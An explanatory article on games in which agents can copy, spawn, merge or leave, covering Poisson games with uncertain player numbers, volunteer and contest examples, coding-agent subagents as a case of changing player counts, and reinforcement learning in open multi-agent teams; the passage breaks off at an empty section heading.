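# Games in which agents can copy themselves, spawn others or merge

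## What a fixed set of players does in a game, and how copying, spawning and merging disturb it

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several decision-makers do. Its models are called games, and each game has a list of players, the units to which it assigns choices, information and a payoff. In the standard definitions, this list is set before play begins and does not change during play.

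Many decision-makers break this rule. A program can start a second copy of itself, a company can set up or buy a rival to its own products, and a bidder in an online auction can register under two names. Modeling such cases requires changing some of the standard definitions, so it helps to see first how those definitions depend on the fixed list of players.

### Games, equilibria and coalitions

The plainest kind of game is the game in strategic form, also known as normal form. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, build it from a finite set *N* of *n* players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player, which gives a number for every combination of actions. Their first example has two people sharing a network. Each runs either a correct version of the traffic software, which slows down when the network is congested (C), or a defective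 version, which does not (D). If both run C, each waits 1 millisecond on average; if both run D, each waits 3. If only one runs D, that user has no delay at all and the other waits 4. The payoffs are the delays with a minus sign, the first user's payoff first:

| | Second user: C | Second user: D |
|---|---|---|
| **First user: C** | −1, −1 | −4, 0 |
| **First user: D** | 0, −4 | −3, −3 |

This game has the same structure as the Prisoner's Dilemma. D gives each user a shorter delay whatever the other does, so both choose D and wait 3 milliseconds. Each would wait only 1 millisecond if both chose C.

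The outcome (D, D) is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. A user who moves alone from (D, D) to C falls from −3 to −4. (C, C) is not an equilibrium, because a user who moves alone to D rises from −1 to 0. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defines an equilibrium as a combination that counters itself. One combination counters another if each player's strategy in the first is the best available reply to the *n* − 1 strategies of the other players in the second. Nash also proved that an equilibrium always exists when players and actions are finite in number and players may randomise. His proof finds a fixed point in the product of the *n* players' strategy spaces, and that product is undefined until *n* is specified.

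In a stochastic game, the players repeatedly play games from a given set, and which game comes next depends on the last game and on what everyone did in it (*Stochastic Games*, course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham). Suppose the two network users play the table above while the line is clear. If both choose D, the line is clogged in the next round and every delay is 2 milliseconds longer. If both choose D again, each has a delay of 5 milliseconds, up from 3 in the first round. Each user therefore has to weigh the immediate gain from an action against its effect on the next game.

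A coalitional game describes what groups of players can achieve, without modelling their individual actions. Its central object is the characteristic function, which gives the worth of every possible coalition. If two hauliers could earn 2 and 3 on their own and 9 by pooling their lorries, for example, the problem is how they should divide the 9. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, distinguished his theory from the cooperative theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Theirs analyses the coalitions that players can form, while his assumes that each participant acts independently, without collaboration or communication.

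### What depends on the list

All of these definitions depend on the list of players, and not only where the letter *N* appears. A joint action, for example, combines everyone's choices, with one entry per player. With two users and two actions each, the table has four cells. With a third user it has eight, and the delays above don't determine the values in any of them.

The payoff vector, like the joint action, has one entry for each player. Shoham and Leyton-Brown note that any game becomes zero-sum (one side's gain is always the other side's loss) if the modeller adds a dummy player whose actions affect nobody and whose payoff makes each total zero. In the network game, the dummy would receive 2, 4, 4 or 6, depending on the cell. Whether a situation counts as pure conflict therefore depends partly on which players the modeller includes.

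The phrase "no player gains by deviating" relies on the list of players to specify both who might deviate and whose strategies stay fixed when someone does. The second use is easy to miss in the usual notation. For example, *Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods* (2024) writes −*i* for "all other players", which is meaningful only if the set of other players is definite. The standard analysis also treats the list as common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows who is playing, knows that the others know it, and so on. Without that, a user working out the best reply to "the other user" may be analysing the wrong game.

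In coalitional games, the list of players determines which coalitions are possible. Two players can form three coalitions (each alone, and both together), three players can form seven, and ten can form 1,023. The characteristic function must assign a worth to each coalition.

Some standard models let the set of active players vary. *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (2019) describes a stochastic game with a "player function", which specifies the players who act in each state of the world. A player in this model may not know which of the others were active. But the active players always come from a set that is fixed in advance. A modeller can make this cover many more cases by listing every player that could ever exist and leaving most of them idle, though this has drawbacks.

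### Unknown numbers and changing numbers

People who say that the number of players "is not fixed" may mean any of three situations, and these call for different tools.

The number of players may be fixed during play but unknown. For example, a network user may share the line with either one other person or five, and cannot tell which. The user then needs to assign a probability to each possible number. Game theorists call this population uncertainty.

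The number of players may change exogenously, meaning for reasons outside the game. For example, colleagues may log on at nine and off at five regardless of what anyone sends over the network. The user then also needs to forecast how many others will be online, because a choice made at half past eight may help or hurt only after the others have arrived.

The players may also change their number through their own actions, which makes the change endogenous. For example, a user can open a second connection that competes for the line like another user. The number of players then depends on choices that players make while considering how the others will respond.

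The last two are easy to confuse. If newcomers join because the line is fast, the present users' restraint attracts them, even though none of those users invited them. A model that treats these arrivals as exogenous will overstate the value of restraint.

### Copy, spawn, split, merge, leave

Five operations cover most of the ways in which a list can change during play.

| Operation | What happens | What it disturbs first |
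|---|---|---|
| Copy | A new instance appears with the same policy as the original | The joint action gains an entry, but the two entries are not independent choices |
| Spawn | An agent creates a new agent, which may differ from it | The newcomer needs its own action set and payoff function |
| Split | Several players take the place of one and divide its resources | One test for profitable deviation becomes several; the possible coalitions multiply |
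| Merge | One player takes the place of two or more and holds their combined resources or goals | Joint deviations become individual ones; some coalitions disappear |
| Leave | A player stops acting for good | The joint action loses an entry, and the payoff of the absent player needs a rule |

(An instance is one running process of an agent. A policy is the rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does.)

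Any of the five can also destroy common knowledge, if it happens where the other players cannot see it.

Merging can change the outcome of a game by changing only the list of players. Suppose the two network users become one player who controls both machines and cares about the sum of the two payoffs. The payoffs are now −2 for (C, C), −4 for either mixed outcome and −6 for (D, D), so the merged player chooses (C, C) and there is no dilemma. Splitting has the opposite effect. If a person who controls both machines and gets −2 hands them to two separate players, the total falls to −6, even though the cables and delays are the same. This merger was easy because both users measured their payoffs in milliseconds, so it made sense to add them. When agents' goals have no common scale, it is much less clear what the merged player should want, and some hold that the mathematics for it does not yet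 exist.

Copying causes a different problem for the equilibrium test. Nash's comparison changes one player's strategy and holds the others fixed. If two entries in the joint action come from one policy, changing that policy changes both, so one can't be varied while the other stays fixed. An analyst can treat the two instances as one player who takes both actions or as two players who happen to think alike, and this choice can change which outcomes count as equilibria.

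*Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formalizes spawning by changing a partially observable stochastic game in two ways. First, the number of living agents varies over time, so the set of joint actions varies too. Second, an agent can spawn another as one of its actions, which directly changes the action set and indirectly changes which states of the world the agents can reach.

### What to count

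All this assumes that we can count the agents. The unit could be at least four things: the instance, the policy, the lineage (an agent and all its descendants) or the owner, or principal, on whose behalf the agents act. These four usually coincide for a single human player but not for software, including products already on sale.

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming assistant, in which a language model, Claude, reads and changes a user's files. According to its documentation, Claude can hand tasks to subagents, each of which works in its own conversation and sends back a result. One kind, the fork, starts with the same standing instructions, tools, model and message history as the conversation it came from, so it is a copy in the terms above. Other subagents count as spawned, because they start fresh from a task message that Claude writes, and may have different instructions and run on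 a different model.

In a typical case under those rules, a user opens a session on Opus, one of Anthropic's models. Claude starts two forks to try two solutions in parallel, and a reviewer, which the user has set to run on Haiku, a cheaper model. The reviewer finds three possible faults and starts a verifier for each. All three verifiers share one definition and also run on Haiku by default. The same user has a second, independent session open with the same settings and no subagents.

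- There are eight instances: seven in the first session and one in the second.
- There are three policies: one for the two main conversations and the two forks, one for the reviewer, one for the verifiers.
- There are two lineages, one descending from each main conversation.
- There is one owner.

These counts depend on how the terms are defined. The count of three policies treats an agent's instructions as part of its policy. If the instructions are treated as part of what the model observes, there are two policies, Opus and Haiku. The reviewer and its verifiers form a smaller lineage inside the larger one. If Claude later resumes the reviewer, the system starts a new run with the old identifier and history, which adds a process but no new identifier. The owner is probably the easiest of the four to identify here, because subagents draw on the same usage limits as the main conversation,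 their permission requests go to the user, and a message from another agent does not count as the user's approval. In a company, though, administrators can install subagent definitions that override the user's own, and then the principal may be the employer.

The choice of unit affects how a resource is divided. Suppose a scheduler has 24 hours of machine time and gives every player an equal share. If instances are players, each gets 3 hours, so the first session gets 21 and the second gets 3. If policies are players, each gets 8, and the two sessions have to share the first policy's portion. If lineages are players, each gets 12, and if owners are players, the single owner gets all 24. Under the instance rule, a session can also gain time by forking. One more fork in the second session makes nine instances and raises that session's share from 3 hours to about 5.3, while the first session's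 share falls from 21 to about 18.7.

Any model in which agents multiply or combine therefore raises three questions, the first of which is who the player is. Models that leave this implicit usually treat each instance as a player.

One problem is whose payoff a decision serves. *Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning* raises it with a reward that agents divide equally, where an extra agent can leave less for each. Suppose three agents share a reward of 12, so each gets 4. One of them can spawn a fourth, which would raise the total to 14 but cut each share to 3.5. An agent that maximises its own payoff does not spawn. An agent that maximises its lineage's total does, because parent and child together get 7, while the parent alone got 4. An agent that maximises its lineage's average does not, because 3.5 is less than 4. The environment is the same in all three cases, and if the agent spawns, the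 other two each lose 0.5.

The rules also determine which operations are allowed, and within what limits. By default, Claude Code permits three layers of subagents below the main conversation and at most 20 running at once, with no cap on the total over a session. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* documentation gave a depth limit of five, which users could not change; now they can. A fork cannot start further forks. OpenAI's *Subagents*, the guide for its programming agent Codex, gives defaults of six open agent threads and a nesting depth of one. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted in March that coding agents now widely support subagents, so limits of this kind already apply to many small populations of agents.

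Claude Code's subagents also leave, when they finish or when the user stops them. A fork returns only its final result to the conversation it came from, and its tool calls stay out of that conversation's history, so the two do not merge.

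## Games with an unknown number of players

A voter rarely knows how many other people will vote, and a driver choosing between two roads does not know how many cars will be on each. The economist Roger Myerson developed the standard way to model such cases. His *Population Uncertainty and Poisson Games* (1994, published in a journal in 1998) defined a general class of games in which the set of players is not common knowledge. One example he analyzed was an election in which voting is costly. He argued that assuming everybody knows the full list of voters can make the analysis of such elections more complicated and less realistic.

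### Types in place of names

A game with population uncertainty has a finite set of types and a finite set of actions. A type describes whatever matters about a player, such as its preferences. A random draw determines how many players of each type there are, and everybody knows the probabilities but not the result. Each individual in the draw is a separate player who knows its own type and maximises its own payoff. The payoff depends only on the player's type, its action, and how many other players choose each action.

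Nash's definition of an equilibrium requires a list of strategies, one for each player, which nobody can write down when the number of players is unknown. Myerson therefore defined a strategy as a rule that gives an action, possibly randomised, for each type of player. The strategy is an equilibrium if no player of any type gains by doing something else while all the others follow it.

When the number of players is unknown, players of the same type must have the same strategy. De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni (2026), in *Group size as selection device*, restate the reason, which is that a player knows which types the others may have but not who they are. Two individuals of the same type have no commonly known feature that tells them apart, so nobody has grounds to expect them to behave differently. Two friends planning a picnic can agree that Ann will bring the corkscrew and Bob won't, but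 in a crowd of unknown size and membership nobody can be singled out in this way. Members of the crowd can still act differently, but only because they have different types or because they randomise.

### What a player learns from taking part

Suppose a game has either one player or three, with equal probability. An outsider assigns each size a probability of 1/2. Someone who learns they are a player should assign 3/4 to the three-player game, because it has three times as many places as the one-player game. If organisers ran 100 games of each size, there would be 400 places to fill, and 300 of them would be in three-player games.

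Haviv and Ravner (2021) give the general derivation in *A survey of queueing systems with strategic timing of arrivals*. Suppose there are *m* potential players, all equally likely to take part, and let π(*i*) be the probability that exactly *i* of them do. If *i* take part, any one person is among them with probability *i*/*m*. By Bayes' rule, a participant should then assign probability *i*π(*i*)/E(*N*) to the game having *i* players, where E(*N*) is the expected number of participants. The pool size *m* cancels out. In the example, E(*N*) is 2, so the probability of three players is 3 × 0.5 / 2, or 3/4.

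This correction is easy to miss. Milchtaich (2004), in *Random-Player Games*, considers a game that is equally likely to have one player or a million identical players. The usual model of incomplete information lists the possible states of the world and gives every player beliefs in every state. If all the players have the same information, this model gives each a probability of 1/2 that others exist. Milchtaich calls that answer wrong, because for any single player the odds are a million to one that there are others. He traces the mistake to the assumption that a player has beliefs even in states where that player does not exist.

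The inference depends on how people become players. If the same woman plays whatever happens, and a coin toss decides only whether two others join her, she learns nothing about the toss from being in the game, and her probability for each outcome should stay at 1/2.

### Why the Poisson distribution is special

Players and outsiders therefore tend to hold different beliefs about how many players a game has. The difference is especially simple when the number of players follows a Poisson distribution. This distribution describes how many events occur when very many independent events are possible and each is unlikely, such as calls to a switchboard in one minute. With mean *n*, the probability of exactly *k* events is e^(−*n*) *n*^*k* / *k*!.

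Suppose we want a player's belief about the number of *other* players to equal an outsider's belief about the *total*. A player who faces *k* others is in a game of size *k* + 1, to which it gives probability (*k* + 1)π(*k* + 1)/*n*. Setting this equal to π(*k*) gives

π(*k* + 1) = π(*k*) × *n* / (*k* + 1).

Every probability now follows from π(0). The next ones are *n*π(0), *n*²π(0)/2 and *n*³π(0)/6, and since they must all add up to 1, π(0) has to be e^(−*n*). The Poisson distribution is therefore the only one that satisfies the condition, which Myerson named environmental equivalence. Taking part is evidence of a larger game, so it raises the total number of players that a player expects from *n* to *n* + 1. After subtracting itself, the player expects *n* others.

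Bayes' rule also implies that, for any distribution of the number of players, a player's expected number of other players is the mean plus the variance-to-mean ratio, minus one. All the games below have two players on average.

| Number of players | Outsider's expected total | Player's expected number of others |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 or 3, equally likely | 2 | 1.5 |
| Poisson with mean 2 | 2 | 2 |
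| 0 or 4, equally likely | 2 | 3 |

Milchtaich gives a stronger uniqueness result, which covers the players' types as well as their number. Full environmental equivalence requires that the number of players is Poisson and that each player receives its type independently. Suppose instead that the number is Poisson, but a coin toss makes all the players red or all of them blue. A red player then has the same belief about the number of other players as an outsider has about the total, but the red player knows that the others are all red and the outsider doesn't.

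Myerson derived Poisson games from general conditions of this kind. *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues, 2020) obtains them as a limit of games with a finite list of potential players, each of whom takes part independently with a small probability. It proves that such games approach a Poisson game as the list grows and the probabilities shrink. If 1,000 people each have a 1 per cent chance of taking part, an outsider expects 10 players, and a player expects 9.99 others. With a million people and a chance of one in 100,000, an outsider still expects 10 players, and a player expects 9.99999 others.

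They mainly study traffic, and they report that the number of cars on one stretch of road in Dublin, counted in ten-minute intervals early on Thursday mornings over two years, roughly followed a Poisson distribution. They claim this fit only for moderate congestion, and the data come from a single road, but the result suggests that the Poisson assumption can be a reasonable description as well as a convenient one.

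Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, rely on a similar approximation in a model of hackers who choose which computer system to search for flaws. If every hacker chooses a system with the same probability, and the expected number who choose it is five, the chance that nobody does is at most e^(−5), or about 0.7 per cent, however many hackers there are. Their main result is that malicious hackers are more likely to be the first to find the flaws in a system whose makers hide how it works. They prove this when there are enough hackers, and the approximation supports their claim that the number needed is realistic.

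### Independent actions and extra labels

Poisson games are also easy to calculate with, thanks to the decomposition property. If the total number of players is Poisson with mean 10, and each player is independently a commuter with probability 0.3 or a tourist with probability 0.7, then the numbers of commuters and tourists are independent Poisson variables with means 3 and 7. Learning that eight commuters have turned up should therefore not change the forecast for tourists, whereas if the total were known to be exactly ten, it would imply that there were two tourists.

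The same holds for actions, because under a given strategy an action is another label that each player acquires independently. The number of players who choose the left-hand road is independent of the number who choose the right-hand road. This is the independent actions property. Myerson showed that if a game has both this property and environmental equivalence, the numbers of players of each type are independent Poisson random variables.

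A modeller can also divide a type into several without changing the equilibria in any way that matters, provided the difference has no bearing on payoffs. For example, tourists could become left-handed and right-handed tourists. The two kinds may then behave differently, but they have the same payoffs and the same beliefs about everyone else, so the same average behaviour of the population is in equilibrium before and after. (This divides a category and adds no players. Splitting a player into several is a different operation, and it can change the outcome, as in the network game.)

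### A volunteer's dilemma

In a volunteer's dilemma, everyone benefits if at least one person does a job, but everyone would prefer that somebody else did it. Suppose the number of players is Poisson with mean 10, each player gains 4 if anyone volunteers, and each volunteer loses 1.

Let each player volunteer with probability *p*. By environmental equivalence, a player expects 10 others, and by decomposition the number of volunteers among them is Poisson with mean 10*p*. The chance that none of them volunteers is therefore e^(−10*p*). Volunteering makes a difference only in that case, so it is worth 4e^(−10*p*) and costs 1. A player is willing to randomise only if the two are equal, which gives

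*p* = ln(4)/10 ≈ 0.139.

On average about 1.39 people volunteer. The chance that nobody does is e^(−1.39), or 0.25, which is the ratio of the cost to the benefit.

Labeling the players does not change this result. Suppose each player is equally likely to wear a red hat or a blue one. In one equilibrium, players in blue hats never volunteer and players in red hats volunteer with probability 0.277. The expected number of volunteers is still 1.39 and the job still goes undone a quarter of the time, as in every equilibrium of this game.

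With exactly ten players, each has only nine others to rely on. In the symmetric equilibrium, each volunteers with probability 0.143, slightly more than before, and the job goes undone 21 per cent of the time. In this example, uncertainty about the number of players makes each one less likely to volunteer.

Hillenbrand and Winter (2017), in *Volunteering under Population Uncertainty*, reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that spreading out the distribution of group sizes around the same mean never lowers the equilibrium rate of volunteering and may raise it. They tested this on 438 people, whose groups had three members for certain, or two, three or four with equal probability, or one, three or five with equal probability. Everyone received €10 if anyone in the group volunteered, and a volunteer paid €4 or €5, depending on the condition. Uncertainty about group size increased volunteering.

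The two conclusions differ because of how people enter the game. In the uncertain conditions, the organisers invited a fixed number of people, drew one group size for the whole session, and divided everybody into groups of that size. Everyone was certain to play, so taking part was no evidence about group size. A subject in the most uncertain condition should have assigned probability 1/3 to each group size of one, three and five. If volunteering costs €4, the equilibrium rate of volunteering is then about 0.59, compared with 0.37 in a group of exactly three.

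If the organisers had instead drawn a size for each group separately and filled the places from a large pool, a subject should have assigned probability 1/9 to being alone, 3/9 to being in a group of three and 5/9 to being in a group of five. With those beliefs, the equilibrium volunteering rate is about 0.31, lower than in a group of exactly three. So the same three sizes with the same frequencies can raise or lower volunteering, depending on whether people should treat their own presence as evidence.

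Hillenbrand and Winter also argue that no equilibrium can rely on one designated volunteer, because that person might be absent. A chance of absence rules out such equilibria only if the players are also anonymous. Suppose instead that they have names, and everyone knows that Ann volunteers whenever she is there, which is 95 per cent of the time. With a benefit of 4, volunteering is worth only 0.2 to anyone else, so the others leave it to her.

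### Contests and markets

In a contest, players spend money to win a prize, as when companies lobby for a licence. Myerson and Wärneryd (2006), in *Population uncertainty in contests*, compare contests with the same expected number of players. If at least one player is certain to take part, total spending in equilibrium is strictly lower when the number of players is uncertain than when everyone knows it.

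In a simple lottery contest for a prize worth 1, each player's chance of winning is its share of total spending. With exactly two players, each spends 1/4 in equilibrium, so the total is 1/2. If there is instead either one player or three, with equal probability, each player assigns probability 3/4 to having two rivals and spends 1/6 in equilibrium. The average number of players is still two, but expected total spending is only 1/3, because competition from a third player adds less to total spending than the absence of any rival takes away.

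The condition that someone must take part is necessary. If a contest has either zero or two players, with equal probability, every player knows that it has a rival and spends 1/4, so expected total spending is 1/4. A contest with exactly one player has the same expected number of players, but that player needs to spend almost nothing.

Myerson and Wärneryd suggest that their result could explain why studies of real lobbying and similar contests find much less spending than other theories predict. The result does imply lower spending, but the gap could have other causes too.

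Firms may also not know how many rivals they have. In a Cournot market, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose the price is 1 minus total output but never below zero, production is free, and the number of firms is Poisson with mean 1. An active firm then expects one rival on average, but it produces 0.4 in equilibrium, while each firm in a market of exactly two produces 1/3. If the others each produce 0.4, two or more rivals make the price zero at any output the firm would consider, so the firm can ignore those cases. Having no rival and having one are equally likely, and an output of 0.4 maximizes the average profit over the two. The difference comes entirely from the price floor. If the price could become negative, the firm would make losses in crowded markets, and it would produce 1/3.

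### Why a list of potential players is not enough

Milchtaich identifies a drawback of using a long list of mostly idle players. If the number of active players has no upper limit, the numbered list must be infinite, and no way of selecting players from it can give all of them the same beliefs about how many others there are.

Suppose player 1 takes part with probability 1/2, player 2 with probability 1/4, player 3 with probability 1/8, and so on, all independently. The expected number of participants is 1. If active, player 1 expects 1/2 a rival on average, while player 2 expects 3/4. Players who are meant to be identical therefore hold different beliefs because of their positions on the list. Some models of auctions with an unknown number of bidders use such a list and assume identical beliefs. These models work only if the number of bidders has an upper limit.

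In a random-player game, the draw instead selects a finite set of points from a space of types, which may be continuous. If each player's type is a random number between 0 and 1, for example, no particular number has a positive chance of appearing, and the players can all have the same beliefs. Games with a fixed list and Myerson's games are special cases of random-player games. Milchtaich also shows that all players share the same beliefs about the number and types of the others exactly when each player's type is an independent draw from one distribution.

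### When the expected size is uncertain too

All the Poisson examples so far assume that everybody knows the mean number of players. De Sinopoli and colleagues drop this assumption and find that doing so can determine which of several equilibria the players reach.

Their example is a new online platform for practising a foreign language. Staying out is worth 0.6, while subscribing is worth 1 if at least one other person subscribes and 0 otherwise. One person in seven is an enthusiast who always subscribes, one in seven is a sceptic who never does, and the other five in seven are undecided. The number of people is Poisson with mean *n*. If *n* is below 1.069, the undecided stay out whatever they expect of each other, and if it is above 6.414, they all subscribe. Between these values there are three equilibria, in which the undecided all stay out, all subscribe, or all randomise.

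Now suppose each person sees only a private and slightly inaccurate estimate of *n*. People with very high estimates subscribe and people with very low ones stay out, so there must be a cutoff in between. A person exactly at the cutoff cannot tell whether the others have higher or lower estimates. If *y* other people are undecided, the number of them above the cutoff is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *y*, so the chance that none is above it is 1/(*y* + 1).

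This puts the cutoff at about 2. When *n* is 2, the chance that no enthusiast turns up is 0.75, and the chance that no undecided person is above the cutoff is 0.53, averaged over the possible values of *y*. The person at the cutoff is therefore alone on the platform with probability 0.75 × 0.53, or 0.40, and subscribing is worth 0.6, the same as staying out. As the errors in the estimates become negligible, the undecided all stay out when *n* is below the cutoff and all subscribe when it is above. If subscribers need at least two others instead of one, the cutoff rises to about 4.4.

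The errors can be tiny, but they have to be private. If a public announcement made *n* common knowledge, all three equilibria would return.

A larger group does not always favour the riskier choice. In another of their examples, a prosecutor questions the members of a gang separately, and denying the crime is worthwhile only if nobody confesses. When the expected number of suspects is large enough, the method selects the equilibrium in which they all confess. De Sinopoli and colleagues cite several laboratory experiments in which group size affected coordination. These experiments support their theory only indirectly, because the theory concerns what people believe about the expected size rather than the actual size.

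### What the draw leaves out

Players in these games cannot change how many players there are. The number is drawn once, before play, and after that no one arrives or leaves and none of the five operations is available. If subscribers to the platform could invite their friends, *n* would depend on their choices, and the calculation of the cutoff would no longer apply.

Copies cause a further problem, because the Poisson shortcuts assume that players choose independently. Suppose the volunteer's dilemma still has 10 players on average, but they come in pairs of copies that always act alike, and the number of pairs is Poisson with mean 5. A player now expects 11 others (its own copy and five more pairs), while an outsider expects a total of 10, so environmental equivalence fails. The number of volunteers is also no longer Poisson, since it is always even. If each pair volunteers with the old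 probability of 0.139, the chance that nobody volunteers rises from 1/4 to 1/2.

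## Open systems, in which agents arrive and leave

The crowd in a Poisson game stays the same from the first move to the last. A team of firefighting robots does not: some run out of suppressant and go off to refill, others break down, and replacements arrive while the fire is still burning. An open multi-agent system is a group of this kind, whose make-up changes while it operates. Saleh Abadi and Soh (2025), in *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems*, distinguish three kinds of openness:

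- Agent openness: agents enter or leave.
- Task openness: tasks appear or disappear, as when a new fire ignites or an old one burns out.
- Type openness, also known as frame openness: an agent's capabilities, preferences or goals change, as when damage shortens a robot's reach.

### The open Dec-POMDP

The usual model of a team whose members each see only part of the situation is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Jonathan Cohen and colleagues extended it to changing teams in 2017. Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues (2026), in *TANDEM*, set out both versions:

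| Component | Dec-POMDP | Open Dec-POMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | A fixed set, all acting at every step | A population *N*, of which only a coalition *I* acts at each step |
| Possible coalitions | None needed | A list of the subsets of *N* that may operate together |
| States of the world | A finite set | The same |
| Actions and observations | One set of each per agent | The same, but only active agents act and observe |
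| Dynamics | One function for the next state, another for the observations | A single function φ for the next state, observations and coalition |
| Reward | One number for the whole team, given the state and everyone's actions | The same, given the actions of the active agents |
| Starting point | A random state | A random state and coalition, drawn together |
| Objective | Expected sum of rewards up to a horizon, usually discounted | The same sum without discounting |

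A "coalition" here is the set of agents present at one moment, and they don't bargain over anything. The main change is in the dynamics, where the function φ(*s*′, *o*′, *I*′ | *a*, *s*, *I*) gives the probability of the next state, observations and coalition, given the current joint action, state and coalition. The same random step therefore determines both how the fire spreads and which agents will be there to fight it. The model also lacks a discount factor, but this matters less, and *MARS-RA* (2026) gives the same model with one.

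The model still has a fixed list of agents, because *N* contains every agent that could ever take part. An absent agent neither acts nor observes. When it returns, it resumes its old history, so it counts as the same player. Each active agent makes its own choices, but the payoff goes to the team as a whole.

This model has no mechanism for tasks to appear or disappear. Saleh Abadi and colleagues add task openness by recording the current tasks in the state and making the available actions depend on them, so a robot cannot spray a fire that is already out.

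### Credit for an unfinished job

These teams usually learn by reinforcement learning, improving by trial and error from rewards. The learning method must determine which earlier action led to a reward (temporal credit assignment) and which agent earned it (structural credit assignment). Both become harder when agents join or leave the team.

Suppose robots A, B and C are fighting a fire that needs 7 units of suppressant within three minutes. Each can try to deliver one unit a minute, and succeeds nine times in ten. The team's payoff is 4 if the fire goes out in time and -4 if it doesn't. All three succeed in the first minute, and then C leaves for good.

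A and B must now succeed in all four of their remaining attempts, which has a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so the team's expected reward is 1.25. Without C's unit, the team would have had no chance of putting out the fire and would have lost 4. C's single action was therefore worth 5.25. But if the method credits each agent only with rewards that arrive while it is present, C gets nothing, because its record ends two minutes before the reward arrives.

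A and B may get the wrong credit too. Many methods train a "critic", a network that estimates the team's expected reward, and reinforce actions that turn out better than the estimate. For a team of three that stays together, the expected reward is 3.58 at the start and 3.87 after a perfect first minute, so the first minute's actions score about +0.30. If C leaves, the expected reward falls to 1.25, and the same actions score −2.33. A critic trained only on full teams would train A and B to stop taking the right actions. If the critic had learned how often members leave, its estimates would be right on average, but the scores would still jump with every departure.

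Now suppose C has only gone to refill and will be back for the third minute. The team has five attempts left, needs four successes and can expect 3.35. In both cases, A and B may see at the start of the second minute that the fire needs four more units and that C is gone. But their prospects depend heavily on whether C will be back for the third minute, which they can't see.

Saleh Abadi and Soh go through the assumptions behind the standard methods and judge how each fares in the two cases:

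| Assumption | An agent leaves for good | An agent is away for a time |
|---|---|---|
| The set of agents is fixed | Fails | Harder to maintain |
| The set of tasks is fixed | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| The rule for rewards is stable | Fails | Harder to maintain |
| The future depends only on the present state and actions (the Markov property) | Unaffected | Harder to maintain |
| The same action in the same state has similar results | Fails | Harder to maintain |

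They also trained two common methods, DQN and MAPPO, on a simulated wildfire with three agents and two initial fires. Both methods earned the most reward when the system was closed, less under agent openness, still less under task openness, and the least when all three kinds of openness occurred together. Training was also noisier and took about 1.2 times as long to settle.

Saleh Abadi and Soh attribute these losses to misplaced credit, but their experiment can't establish that. A team whose members have to stop and recharge will put out fewer fires however well it learns, and the comparison does not separate this effect from bad learning. The "absent" agents also remained on the program's list, staying in place and doing nothing, so the experiment covers temporary absence but not permanent departure.

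### Networks that accept a team of any size

An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs. The simplest way to use one in an open system is to set a maximum number of agents and tasks, fill the empty places with dummy values ("padding") and block actions that are currently impossible ("masking"). This fails when the number of agents or tasks exceeds the maximum.

*PLATO* (Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues, 2026) does not need a preset maximum number of agents or tasks. Each agent describes the current team by the mean, variance, minimum and maximum of every feature, such as remaining suppressant, so the description is the same size for two agents or two hundred. The network computes a "query" from these statistics and a "key" from each current task. It then scores how well each key fits the query and turns the scores into probabilities. For example, if two fires score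 2 and 1 and doing nothing scores 0, the agent picks these options with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a third fire appears with a score of 2, those probabilities become 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05, and the new fire gets 0.40. The network needs no new output.

The critic, which PLATO uses only in training, works on a graph that links agents to the tasks they can act on. The graph gains and loses nodes as agents and tasks arrive and leave, and the critic averages over the nodes present.

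The summary loses information. Two robots with 1 and 3 units of suppressant have the same mean, minimum, maximum and population variance as four robots with 1, 1, 3 and 3, although the larger team can do more. Such confusions are still rarer with four statistics than with the mean alone.

In the most open wildfire setting, PLATO scored an average of 80.5 on a 3×3 grid, against 47.2 for the best alternative. On a 4×4 grid it scored 149.3, against 80.6 for the runner-up, a simple rule of "fight the strongest fire". After training on a 3×3 grid, PLATO did significantly better than the other methods on a 5×5 grid. But after training on a 2×3 grid, it scored only 5.0 on a 3×3 grid, while an older method scored 27.2. These transfer tests changed the map and the fires but kept the same team, so they don't show that the policy works with teams much larger than those it trained on.

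During training, a critic can use the full state of the world, but in use each agent has only its own view and may not know, for instance, how much suppressant a teammate has left. TANDEM addresses this mismatch by using one critic to make two estimates of how much better or worse than expected an action is, a central one from the full state and a local one from what the agent will be able to see. If both estimates are positive or both are negative, the agent learns from the local one. If their signs differ, TANDEM mixes in the central one, with a weight that grows with the size of the disagreement. For example, if the central estimate is +2 and the local one is −1, a typical weight of 0.76 on the central estimate means the agent learns from a score of about +1.3.

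Saleh Abadi and colleagues compared TANDEM with six other methods in nine settings. TANDEM had the highest average score in eight, and beat all six methods by a statistically significant margin in five. Its lead was small or absent in the settings with changing teams. In the open wildfire setting, TANDEM scored 290.1 and the next method 284.5. In a more open version, MAPPO scored higher than TANDEM, 315.3 to 306.6, but the difference was not significant. Switching off the mixing lowered TANDEM's score in the open wildfire setting to 272.6 but made no significant difference in the more open version. Each method was trained only once, so another run could change the order where the scores are close.

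Both methods train the whole team together. In open ad hoc teamwork, by contrast, an agent has to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates that come and go. GPL (Rahman and colleagues, 2021) infers each teammate's type and uses a graph network to handle a varying number of teammates. It trains one agent and leaves the others' policies fixed. *Individual Planning in Open and Typed Agent Systems* (2016) also takes the viewpoint of one agent, which may have rivals as well as teammates. The other agents can leave and return, but no new ones can enter.

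### What the competitions found

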